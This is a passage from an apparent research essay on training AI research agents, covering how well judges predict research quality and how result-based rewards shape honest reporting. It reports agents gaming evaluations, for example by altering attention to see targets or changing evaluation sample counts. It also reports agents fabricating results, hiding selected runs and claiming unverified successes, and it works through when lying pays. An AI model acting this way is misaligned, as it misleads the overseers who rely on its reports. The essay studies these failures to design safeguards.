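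| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas led on all four measures before the work was done and trailed on all four afterwards, although with 43 projects these final differences could be chance. The AI ideas' scores fell further, and that difference was statistically significant on every measure. Reviewers of the finished papers considered more factors and noticed weaknesses that the first reviewers had overlooked.

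The human ideas kept almost the same average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness after they were carried out, but Si and colleagues found that the first reviewers' scores for individual ideas mostly correlated only weakly with the later scores. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about what current models propose. The finding about judges may stay relevant for longer. These reviewers were about right on average for human proposals but overrated AI proposals by up to 1.9 points on the three specific measures, perhaps because people who write fluently have usually thought carefully. A judge trained on their scores would learn the same bias, and an agent trained on the judge's scores would learn to write more of the proposals it overrates. The graders in Kirgis and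 colleagues' study also rated the agents' first hypotheses higher than the finished papers, though this was partly because the agents ran poor experiments.

### Will experts like the proposal?

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest comparison of models with scientists, and covers biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. The researchers gave 26 models the puzzle and background from each of 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review), without the original hypotheses, and asked for new ones. Scientists then rated five of the new hypotheses for their own paper on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

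Three models from 2025 rated the same hypotheses, and no model's scores correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality. The models scored almost everything slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely increased the spread. Other automated measures, including several that compare an idea's wording or meaning with existing text, performed near chance at picking the more novel of two ideas.

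Training on the scientists' own ratings helped a good deal. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model, and its biology version matched the scientist's preference in 69% of pairs for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. For comparison, they calculated from 26,731 conference submissions that two reviewers preferred the same paper in a pair 61% of the time.

A judge trained on these ratings would also learn the scientists' preferences. The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own work. They also gave an idea's rated probability about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty when judging whether they wanted to adopt it. This caution was strongest in biology and medicine, where Bao and colleagues suggest it comes from the high cost of failed experiments. An agent whose experiments take minutes has less reason to be cautious, but a reward based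 on such a judge would still teach it caution.

Scientists also occasionally proposed null hypotheses, which are explicit claims that something has no effect or that two things don't differ. Every model did so less often, including research agents with web access. A result-blind reward doesn't penalize honest null results, but it won't encourage an agent to hypothesize that a popular assumption is false unless the judge scores such hypotheses highly. Bao and colleagues attribute the models' shortage of null hypotheses to the published literature they learn from, which contains few such claims. They also found fewer null claims in abstracts after ChatGPT's release in 2022, though the timing alone can't show that language models caused the change.

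The TASTE benchmark tests newer models on AI safety proposals. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them. At first, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. After discussing their disagreements in pairs, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements in which they reported strong confidence. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one of these researchers scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agree with those choices about 77% of the time, or 83% by a stricter method that covers only 50 of the pairs.

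Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The other 18 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest at other work, scored within the range that chance could produce. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting.

Part of the gap comes from the models misunderstanding the task. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to test defences against an attack nobody has designed yet. The researchers and the models were both told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by that standard anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it scored only about a quarter on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage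 points.

Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal. An experiment could resolve the disagreements about facts, and a second reading would correct the misreadings, but no experiment can establish how much novelty should count. A commenter on the LessWrong post by Baig and colleagues doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals alone, and then an hour to discuss them.

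Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, gave eight models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning paper and two possible next steps, one recommended by the paper's authors and one from a similar paper. Each model saw 80 such pairs, from 19 papers, in both orders. Depending on the model, it chose the recommended step both times for 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, while random guessing would give 25%. In a small pilot, ten people chose the recommended step in 61.1% of their answers, but they saw each pair in only one order, so the figures aren't comparable.

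Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choice as correct, and nobody knows which direction would have turned out better. Their more useful finding is that the models often disagreed with the authors in the same way. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the other direction, often one that scaled up or generalised a method. An agent and a judge that use different models may therefore share such a preference, and a panel of several models may not remove it.

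Some smaller studies report better agreement. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), a judge trained on citations matched two annotators' views of which proposal would have more impact in 46 of 60 cases, though matching people's opinions doesn't show that the judge can predict impact. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, compared with 58% agreement among the experts, but the test used only ten pairs of completed AI-written reports.

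### How high the limit stands

The bell-curve model puts the main results on one scale. The last column gives the agent's expected gain from following each judge, as a share of what it would gain by following a perfect judge.

| Target | Judge | Accuracy | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Panels of five experts (Wen and colleagues) | 49% | None |
| Success | Trained model, same pairs (Wen and colleagues) | 64% | 44% |
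| Success | Trained models, full test sets (Wen and colleagues; Mule and colleagues) | 77% | 75% |
| Influence | Grant panels, top-scoring funded grants (Fang and colleagues) | About 53% | 10% |
| Experts' approval | Model trained on scientists' ratings, biology (Bao and colleagues) | 62–69% | 37–56% |
| Experts' approval | Best of 19 general models (Baig and colleagues) | 60% | 31% |

The shares are approximate. Several of the studies left out nearly tied pairs, which makes a judge look better than it would on random pairs. The rule about both orders makes some models look worse.

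The limit on how well a judge can predict expert approval comes largely from disagreement among the experts. Suppose conference reviewers share a common opinion and depart from it only through independent errors. If two of them agree on 61% of pairs, their scores have a correlation of 0.34, and each reviewer's correlation with the common opinion is the square root of that, 0.58. A judge that knew the common opinion perfectly would then agree with any one reviewer on only about 70% of pairs. The model that Bao and colleagues trained is already close to this, although its ratings came from different people doing a different task. Better models can't raise agreement much further, but better procedures for collecting opinions can, as the discussions among the TASTE researchers showed.

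General models show little sign of getting better at judging research ideas in advance. TASTE tested 19 models released between October 2025 and August 2026, when models were improving rapidly on most other tests, and only one did better than chance. The fast gains on TasteVal came from models that could run experiments and learn from the scores, which a model judging ideas in advance can't do.

Training has raised accuracy most for predicting success, but the best published figure was 77% in both 2025 and 2026. A much smaller model can now reach it, though on a different and possibly easier set of pairs. The low scores outside NLP suggest that models need to learn from results in each field they judge. Research agents could supply these results quickly in fields where an experiment takes minutes, if somebody verifies what they report.

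There is no comparable supply of data on influence. Some of the grant data are decades old, and they cover only human panels, so they can't show a trend. Citations take years to accumulate, and work the field already likes tends to get more of them. A developer can therefore expect a judge to become fairly good at estimating how likely a hypothesis is to be true well before it can estimate how much the answer would matter.

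## What happens when agents are rewarded for their results

Judges can't foresee everything that matters, so an obvious remedy is to run the experiments and reward the agent based on the results. A developer can make those results hard to fake by running the experiments and calculating the scores without the agent's involvement. This addresses the main objection so far, that rewarding results encourages an agent to fabricate or exaggerate them. The remaining question is whether an agent rewarded this way learns which hypotheses are worth testing.

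### An agent that proposes but does not report

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Three of them had earlier found that AI-written ideas lost their lead over human ideas once researchers carried them out, so the group built a system that carries out ideas automatically. The model being trained only describes an idea in ordinary language. A second model turns the description into changes to an existing program. It drafts ten versions and revises those that don't fit the program, up to twice each. A scheduler sends the first version that fits to a machine with the necessary chips, which runs the experiment and returns a score. The first model never writes a report, so it cannot exaggerate its results.

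The ideas concerned two problems in AI development. In the post-training problem, a small language model learns to solve mathematics questions by reinforcement learning. The agent had to suggest improvements to the standard recipe, which reached 48.0% accuracy on a separate validation set. This recipe uses GRPO, a method that compares several answers to one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the pre-training problem, a model with 124 million parameters learns to predict web text, and the agent had to reduce the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) after 25 minutes of training. The reward was the accuracy in the first problem and 1 divided by the loss in the second. An idea whose code failed to run earned zero.

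Even this arrangement needed protection against reward hacking. During early development, several ideas changed the small model's attention mechanism so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict. An agent can exploit a flawed test in this way without misreporting anything. Si and colleagues therefore fixed the evaluation settings and had the model predict one token at a time in the final test. For the mathematics problem, they kept the validation code in a separate file that the coding model could not open or change.

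### A better average without a better best idea

Si and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, to propose ideas. In each round it proposed 256 ideas for the post-training problem or 128 for the pre-training problem, and the system tried to run them all. Average post-training accuracy rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, and average pre-training reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. But the score of the best idea in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend on either problem. This is a serious failure for research, because a laboratory can use one excellent recipe and discard the rest.

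The averages are well below the 0.48 of the standard recipe because failed ideas count as zero. Even if every idea that ran had only matched the existing program, an increase in the share of ideas that ran from 53% to 71% would have raised average accuracy from 0.253 to 0.343. On the pre-training problem, an increase from 63% to 80% would explain the whole gain. So the averages could have improved as much as they did without any idea becoming better.

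The pre-training reward also gave the agent very little reason to try ambitious ideas. The existing program had a loss of 3.255, which earns a reward of 0.307. The best idea that Si and colleagues found by any method had a loss of 3.141, which earns 0.318, less than 4% more. An idea that good would have to run successfully over 96% of the time to earn as much on average as a trivial change that always runs.

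The agent's proposals became narrower. In the first round, 51 of the 128 pre-training proposals were versions of two simple ideas, and by the end 119 were. One replaced a standard way of rescaling the values inside the network with another, and the other averaged the model's parameters over successive checkpoints. The agent also came to write much less reasoning before each proposal. In the first 20 rounds, ideas that followed longer reasoning ran successfully less often. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which were harder to turn into working code.

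A better coding model or a different reward might therefore help. Trehan and Chopra used this choice as one of their tests of research taste. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B picked the better coding model, the next step the original researchers had recommended, while Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to change what the training optimises.

*REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for Opus's choice. It describes an agent trained to suggest improvements to a commercial recommender system. The reward came from a verifier, a model that had learnt from the successes and failures of past changes to the software. The agent increasingly proposed ideas from a few families of methods, and a more accurate verifier made this worse. As the verifier's accuracy at ranking two ideas rose from 55% to 67% and then 83%, the largest family's share of the proposals rose from 49.1% to 58.8% and then 62.5%.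 Training used predicted results instead of running each new idea, so crashed programs probably can't explain all of the narrowing. A reward that correctly identifies the family with the best average will still push the agent to propose little else. The average reward improved on the training task but declined slightly on other tasks.

Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Scientist World*. They converted 1,000 AI papers into environments where an agent tries to beat the paper's method. Rewarding a small model for real experimental results raised its performance at proposing ideas by 158%. On the median environment kept out of training, its ideas did about as well as those of leading models when the same strong model carried them out. The variety of problems may have helped, since the agent in the earlier experiment saw only one prompt for each problem.

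But a better median doesn't show that the best ideas improved. It describes typical ideas, and typical rewards improved in the earlier experiment too. Each environment also fixes the research question and the measure of progress, so the model may have learnt which methods to try but couldn't have learnt which questions to ask.

### Showing the agent results without training on them

Si and colleagues also used the scores in evolutionary search. A model proposes a batch of ideas, the system runs them, and the next prompt includes some of the ideas with their scores. At first, the model writes half of the next batch by combining ideas that beat the existing program and half by looking for something new. The share of combinations grows in later rounds. The scores affect the model's proposals only through the prompt, since its parameters never change.

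With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this search raised the best accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4% within ten rounds. The best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem reached 68.8%. On the pre-training problem, the search's best recipe, from Claude Opus 4.5, cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. Each search on this problem tried about 800 ideas, while reinforcement learning tried about 8,700.

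The comparison is not quite fair, because the search used much stronger models than Qwen3-30B. In a fairer comparison, GPT-5 proposed the same number of ideas with and without seeing earlier results, and it did clearly better with them from the second batch onwards. So the study is good evidence that showing results to an agent helps, but weaker evidence that this works better than training on them.

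Search can also become narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found early that a simpler form of the training algorithm worked better, used it in every later round, and soon stopped improving. Of the three models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 clearly continued to find better ideas.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Si and colleagues briefly tried three ways to keep reinforcement learning from narrowing the agent's ideas. Adding earlier ideas and scores to the prompt made no significant difference in the first rounds, so they stopped that experiment. A bonus for longer answers kept the reasoning long, but the total reward stopped rising. A penalty for sharing words with the previous round's ideas kept the wording varied but did not make the scores rise any more clearly.

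Varied wording may be the wrong target, because in the training that Zou and colleagues studied, measures of variety in wording changed by only 2–8%, while measures of variety in methods changed by 18–29%. To correct for this, they label each idea with its family of methods and reduce the reward for families that usually score well. They exempt the best idea from each family in a batch, so a strong idea doesn't lose reward for belonging to a popular family. On a public benchmark built from records for fast pre-training, the largest family made up 34% of proposals with this method and 62% with ordinary GRPO. The practical gain was smaller when the researchers tested ideas on the recommender system, where at least one of the top three worked in 83% of cases with the correction and 79% without it.

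A developer can instead reward the best attempt in a group. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.5, while a bold one scores 0.9 one time in ten and zero otherwise. The bold idea averages 0.09, but the best of eight independent bold attempts averages 0.51. An agent rewarded for the best of eight would therefore prefer eight bold attempts to eight safe ones. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes how researchers first used such rewards for questions with right and wrong answers, where a group succeeds if any attempt is right, and later extended them to continuous scores. One purpose was to keep the model's attempts diverse.

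Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, use a smoother version of this idea. Their agent maximises

log E[e^(βR)],

where E is the average over its attempts, R is the reward and β controls how much the highest rewards count. When β is close to zero, the agent in effect maximises its average reward. When β is very large, only the best possible reward matters. In the example above, the safe idea is still ahead at β = 5, but the bold one overtakes it at β = 6.

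They compared several versions on a competition to write the fastest program for a particular calculation on an Nvidia H100 chip. All the versions in this table could build on their own earlier solutions.

| Training | Fastest program (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| None | 2,061 |
| Average reward | 1,986 |
| Higher rewards count more, fixed β | 1,484 |
| Higher rewards count more, adjustable β | 1,203 |

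The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds. Training on average reward barely improved on no training, which fits what Si and colleagues found about the best ideas in their experiment. But the comparison covers only one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions. Building on earlier solutions mattered even more than the objective, since the version with an adjustable β reached only 5,274 microseconds when it couldn't build on them.

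Their method trains a model separately for each problem, without trying to prepare it for others. It shows how a developer can reward discoveries, but not how an agent could learn to judge which hypotheses are worth testing in other problems.

*HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write search procedures that a second model follows. Until the agent matches the best published score, the method measures each gain as a share of the remaining distance to that score. Otherwise, when scores are close together, a breakthrough would receive only slightly more reward than a trivial change. The method also gives extra weight to the best attempts in each group, and the combination worked better than ordinary GRPO. However, the second model can reach a different solution each time it follows the same procedure, so a high score may come from a good procedure or a lucky run.

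### Good choices and good luck

A single result is weak evidence of whether a choice was good. Suppose good choices succeed 30% of the time and poor ones 20%, and an agent is equally likely to have made either. The probability that the choice was good rises from 50% to only 60% after a success, and falls to only 47% after a failure.

Luck matters less when the reward is based on the average, because good and bad luck cancel out over many attempts. The agent needs more experiments, but chance doesn't push it in a consistent direction. Rewarding the best attempt removes much of this protection. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) illustrates the risk with two slot machines. One always pays $1. The other pays $50 once in a hundred plays and otherwise nothing, so it averages 50 cents. A learner that wins $50 on the second machine cannot tell from that one payment whether the machine is better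 or the win was luck.

Hypothesis C in the earlier example also failed 97 times out of 100, yet it was the best choice. Whether a developer should reward rare high scores depends on what they represent. A fast program is useful however the agent found it, and anyone can time it again. But a high score caused by measurement error is useless, and an agent rewarded for its best score has a reason to choose experiments with noisy measurements.

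Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates progress. If 16 ideas are equally good and each measurement has a typical error of 3 points, the top-scoring idea will appear about 5 points better than it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in systems that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better. The final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on separate questions when the systems used 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when they used 256. After the first rewrite, only 4–39% of new versions were real improvements, depending on the setting.

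The reported gain was too high, although nobody had falsified a score. Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not reliably improve the final results. Hu and Tang could correct the gain on average by testing the first and current versions on 64 fresh questions, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The 69.4% from evolutionary search is probably somewhat too high for the same reason, since it was the best of about 500 ideas scored on the same validation set.

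People also judge decisions by how they turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told participants about medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes. Participants rated the same decision as better reasoned when it had turned out well, although those who were asked thought outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings. A person who scores an agent's choice of experiment after seeing the result may make the same mistake, and a model trained on such scores could learn it. The model auditors in Kanke's study saw the results before ranking the experiments by research value, so their rankings may partly reflect luck.

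People can still learn from being judged on outcomes. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts, for their reasoning, for both or for neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasters who answered for both made better forecasts than those who answered only for reasoning, and shared knowledge more effectively than those who answered only for accuracy.

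The tournament is good evidence that judgement can be learned from outcomes, but its conditions were unusually favourable. Each person could make many forecasts, so luck could average out. Forecasters could not choose easier events to predict the way an agent can choose easier hypotheses. They also earned good scores for accurate probabilities whether or not the event happened, while an agent rewarded only for successful experiments earns nothing for correctly predicting a failure.

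### When important results take years

Even a reliable result may come too late to be useful in training. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can often check a candidate immediately, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. At 12 minutes per experiment, the median in Kanke's study, an agent running one at a time can finish about 44,000 in a year. If another kind of research takes five years to show its value, the agent receives no reward for it during that time. Training on whatever results are available will therefore mostly teach the agent to do well on quick experiments.

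Zou and colleagues give an example from recommender systems. Changing the formula the system optimises can improve its score immediately. Modelling a user's different interests may gain less at first, but could be more valuable over repeated development. An agent rewarded for the first result will learn to prefer changing the formula. Si and colleagues' 25-minute limit could have a similar effect, since an idea that helps only in longer training earns nothing extra. They did not test whether their best ideas would still work with larger models or other data.

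Developers also make this selection when they choose which research to turn into training problems. Lu and colleagues started with 124,816 papers and removed low-quality papers and those that mainly contributed theory, a benchmark, a data set or a single finding. Among the remaining 21,354, they favoured good papers whose experiments needed little computing. These choices are sensible for building environments that can score an agent automatically. But an agent trained only in these environments would never earn a reward for producing a theory or a data set, which may matter mainly because of what other researchers later do with it.

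A developer could wait for some of the later results, or train a model to predict them from early signs. Waiting leaves few examples to learn from, while the model's predictions can be wrong, as a judge's advance assessments can. Agents still need results to discover where they and their judges are wrong. But when a developer rewards those results directly, the agent learns to favor work that succeeds reliably and shows its success early, even when a riskier or slower project would be worth more.

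## Separate rewards for the report and for the choice of problem

Si and colleagues kept their agent from exaggerating its results by never letting it write a report. Most research agents do write reports, because people need to know what a study found. A developer who wants such an agent to report honestly and learn which hypotheses are worth testing can split its reward in two. The reporting reward depends on whether the report matches what the agent did and observed, regardless of the result. The selection reward depends only on what an independent re-run finds.

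Let *L* be the record of everything the agent ran and *m* its report. The reporting reward F(*m*, *L*) is 1 if every number in the report matches the record, the report mentions every run that tested the hypothesis, and the evidence supports the conclusion. Otherwise it is 0. The agent can earn a reward of 1 for any record, even one full of null results and crashed programs, by describing it accurately.

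The re-run either succeeds (*z* = 1) or fails (*z* = 0). The total reward is

R = F(*m*, *L*) + D × S × *z*,

where S is the size of the selection reward, and D is 1 if the developer re-runs the study and 0 otherwise. The scheme works as intended only if the report *m* has no influence on D or *z*.

The agent keeps its reporting reward even if a re-run fails to reproduce its result. An honest experiment can produce a false positive and a re-run can miss a real effect, so the failure doesn't prove that the agent lied. If the developer took the reward away, it would depend on the result again.

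Nobody appears to have trained a research agent with both rewards. The case for doing so rests on simple models of incentives and on experiments with parts of the scheme.

### What a lie earns

Suppose that an agent gets a null result for a false hypothesis, and that checking the records catches a false claim of success with probability 0.2.

Under a result-based reward, the developer might give a reward of 1 for each claimed success, or a penalty of 2 instead if the check catches a false claim. When an experiment fails, an honest report earns 0, while a lie with a 20% chance of being caught earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. The penalty would have to exceed 4 for honesty to earn more.

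A reporting reward of 1 reverses this without any fine. The agent earns 1 for an honest report and 0.8 for a lie. But it earns the same amount for testing a hypothesis with a 30% chance of being true as for one with a 2% chance, so it has no reason to choose its hypotheses well.

The developer therefore adds a selection reward of 5 for a hypothesis that succeeds in an independent re-run. Suppose that, to save money, the developer re-runs only the claimed successes. If 5% of false hypotheses pass a re-run by chance, an agent that falsely claims success gains 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 on average and still loses 0.2. Lying again earns a higher average reward than honest reporting, even though every re-run was independent and nobody tampered with any of them.

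Now suppose the developer re-runs 20% of all studies, drawn at random. Lying no longer affects the chance of a re-run, so the agent gains nothing by it and still loses 0.2. Leaving aside passes by chance, the agent earns an average selection reward of 0.2 × 5 × 0.30 = 0.30 for the hypothesis with a 30% chance and 0.02 for the one with a 2% chance.

| Reward | Honest report of the null result | False claim of success | Gain from lying |
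|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per claimed success, fine of 2 if caught | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 for a faithful report | 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| The same, plus 5 if a claimed success passes a re-run | 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| The same, plus 5 if a randomly drawn study passes a re-run | 1.05 | 0.85 | −0.20 |

Both figures in the last row include 0.05 because the false hypothesis may be drawn and pass by chance, whatever the agent reported. Such passes also reduce the relative difference in reward between good and bad choices. If true hypotheses always pass and 5% of false ones do, the rewards for the two hypotheses are 0.335 and 0.069, so the reward for the better one is about 5 times as large instead of 15 times.

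Re-running only claimed successes can work. In this example, a selection reward below 4 would make lying unprofitable, and so would a large enough fine. But the agent can make lying profitable again by choosing noisier tests. If 20% of false hypotheses passed a re-run, the lie would gain 1 instead of 0.25. Random re-runs don't depend on balancing the reward and fine against the rate of false passes.

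They do make learning slower. Telling the earlier data and architecture hypotheses apart took 137 accurate tests of each kind. If the developer re-runs one study in five, the agent has to complete about 685 studies of each kind.

A developer could save some of this effort by setting the reward in inverse proportion to the chance of a re-run. For example, it could re-run half of the claimed successes and give a reward of 2 for a pass, and re-run a tenth of the claimed nulls and give a reward of 10 for a pass. The average reward then equals the chance of passing, whatever the agent claimed. This works only for an agent trained on its average reward. An agent trained on its best attempt would have a reason to report its successes as nulls for a chance at the reward of 10.

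Like any flat reward, the reporting reward lets the agent collect points by running trivial experiments. Scoring a faithful report 0 and an unfaithful one −1 if the check detects it prevents this, while lying still loses the agent 0.2 points on average.

### Evaluation code and test data

A re-run protects the selection reward only if the agent cannot influence how the developer measures success. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in mathematics and machine learning, forbids agents to change metrics, test sets or fixed settings. It describes early experiments in which an agent changed the number of samples in an evaluation, supposedly to make it faster. The change happened to improve the scores, which gave the agent's method an unfair advantage over the baselines. If the developer had repeated the experiment with the agent's own code, the re-run would have reproduced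 the improvement.

Test data need the same protection. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) points out that AI scientist systems can produce many candidate results quickly and choose among them with a reward function that may use the test results several times. A re-run on the same test data would repeat much of the luck that helped the chosen result win, so the developer should use fresh data where possible.

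In the physical sciences, a developer may not be able to afford many re-runs. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is making hypotheses almost free while physically testing them stays expensive. It recommends using simulations to filter ideas but not to replace real experiments, partly because agents are good at reward hacking. An agent whose selection reward came from simulated re-runs could learn to propose hypotheses that are true only in the simulator.

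### When the experiment goes badly

The reporting reward matters most when an experiment has failed, and models may be most likely to cheat then. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal signal of how badly a task is going. They extracted it from three open models' responses to everyday stories with no examples of reward hacking. The signal rose as failures accumulated, and on difficult or impossible programming tasks it rose over the steps leading up to a hack.

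Reducing the signal moderately made one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less. Reducing it further made the model read failing tests as passing. The further reduction would be a poor choice for a research agent, because an agent can't report a failure it doesn't recognise. The signal also doesn't always identify cheating. In GPT-OSS-20B, it distinguished runs with cheating from honest successes but not from honest failures.

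A developer can make matters worse by rewarding impressive papers. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a system that wrote several drafts, scored them by NeurIPS conference criteria, and kept the best. When an experiment had gone wrong, the reports usually admitted that the method had not been tested properly, but some contained realistic numbers that matched no experiment. The researchers suspect that drafts with higher invented results won the comparison. They didn't test this explanation, but it shows how a reward can favour fabrication even when it is used only to choose between drafts and not to train the model.

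An automated reviewer is a risky source for the reporting reward. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, reports that audits found such reviewers overrate papers written by language models and penalise statements that criticise the work or point out risks. A developer who used one would lower the reward for the reports that the scheme should encourage.

### Records that the agent cannot rewrite

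A developer can give a reporting reward only with a complete record to compare with the report, and agents often fail to leave one. *Into the Unknown* (2026) presents 135 submissions from nine agents that each worked on 15 papers. The agents had to provide, among other files, a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, training logs for every random seed and a record of attempted work. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 submissions. Only one submission, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was both honest and complete.

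The record has to include experiments that the report leaves out. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case study in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set. They mentioned this selection only in passing or left it out, although their transcripts showed that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed selection that the task didn't allow. F(*m*, *L*) therefore has to check for missing runs as well as false numbers.

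Some research systems already create records as the agent works. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* gives each experiment a card on which the agent must write its motivation, its prediction and the result that would prove the prediction wrong. The agent can't change these entries once the experiment starts. In the version without the database of research preferences, one experiment improved the score by 2.6 points, but the system recorded the hypothesis as falsified because the experiment's card had required 3 points. An audit of the code found no breach of the experimental rules in either version.

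The two versions differed mainly in where the research direction came from, and their records looked equally honest. This supports the idea that a developer can keep honest reporting separate from the choice of problems. But it is weak evidence for the reward scheme, because nobody trained the agents on a reward for either reporting or choosing problems. Different researchers also ran the two versions, and both versions required agents to state what would prove them wrong.

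A card can't guarantee a good test either. As Kanke found, an agent can set itself an easy threshold. In the robot study, the highest score came from the best of five settings, all tried on the data used for the final evaluation. The record included this selection, but the confidence interval around the score was not adjusted for it.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) uses a simpler log. Before each experiment, the agent records its motivation, the relevant literature, the exact change and the computing budget. Afterwards, it adds the result and a short interpretation. It runs only one experiment at a time, so each result can be matched to one hypothesis. Since the agent writes both entries, a developer basing a reward on the log would have to check it against output that the agent didn't write.

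*Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes an append-only log of accepted, discarded and crashed attempts. A developer can return to any earlier version and rerun its analysis. But the agent itself labels whether each attempt succeeded, and keeping a permanent log doesn't correct a wrong label. The reporting reward should therefore use the raw output and treat the agent's labels as part of the report.

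Such checks can make a large difference. In one test described in the survey of AI scientist systems, an agent with only written instructions claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none passed verification. The gap between claims and verified results closed only when the system itself required evidence before accepting a claim.

### Why strong pay for one task weakens another

Even with good records, the agent must divide its time between the work that earns each reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in human work. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests did not measure.

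In their model, a worker divides a limited amount of attention among several tasks. Raising the pay for one task makes time spent on the others more expensive, because the worker gives up more pay to do them. Suppose an employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, and the worker doesn't mind uncertain pay. The best pay rate for task 1 is then

V₁ − *k* × V₂,

where V₁ and V₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, and *k* is how much effort on task 2 each extra unit of effort on task 1 displaces.

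For a research agent, task 1 could be searching for good hypotheses and task 2 could be reporting carefully. If an extra unit of effort is worth 1 in searching and 2 in reporting, and each unit of searching displaces half a unit of reporting, the best reward rate for searching is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. The developer should then offer no selection reward, even if it can measure good choices perfectly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same conclusion in their example of a home contractor. A homeowner can easily see whether the work finishes on time, but not how carefully it was done. If careless work has no value and the contractor can use each hour for either speed or care, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for speed. This result depends on their assumption that people will do some work without a bonus. For a research agent, the equivalent of that willingness is whatever care it learnt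 before the selection reward was introduced, and training on a strong selection reward could gradually remove it.

The hybrid scheme is less extreme because the developer measures reporting, though imperfectly. In the worked example, a false report lowers the agent's reward by 0.2 on average. Suppose the agent could raise a hypothesis's chance of success from 30% to 55% by spending its reporting time on the search instead. With random re-runs, it would gain 0.25 in selection reward. If the check catches careless errors as often as lies, the agent would lose only 0.2 and would learn to write careless reports. Similar neglect could partly explain the missing records in *Into the Unknown*, but the benchmark can't show why the agents left them out.

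A developer can respond by checking reports more often or by shrinking the selection reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that rules can replace incentives when an employer can't measure a task well. Their example is an office that bans personal telephone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit. Locking the evaluation code is a similar rule, which prevents one form of cheating without requiring the developer to detect it.

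### OpenAI's confessions

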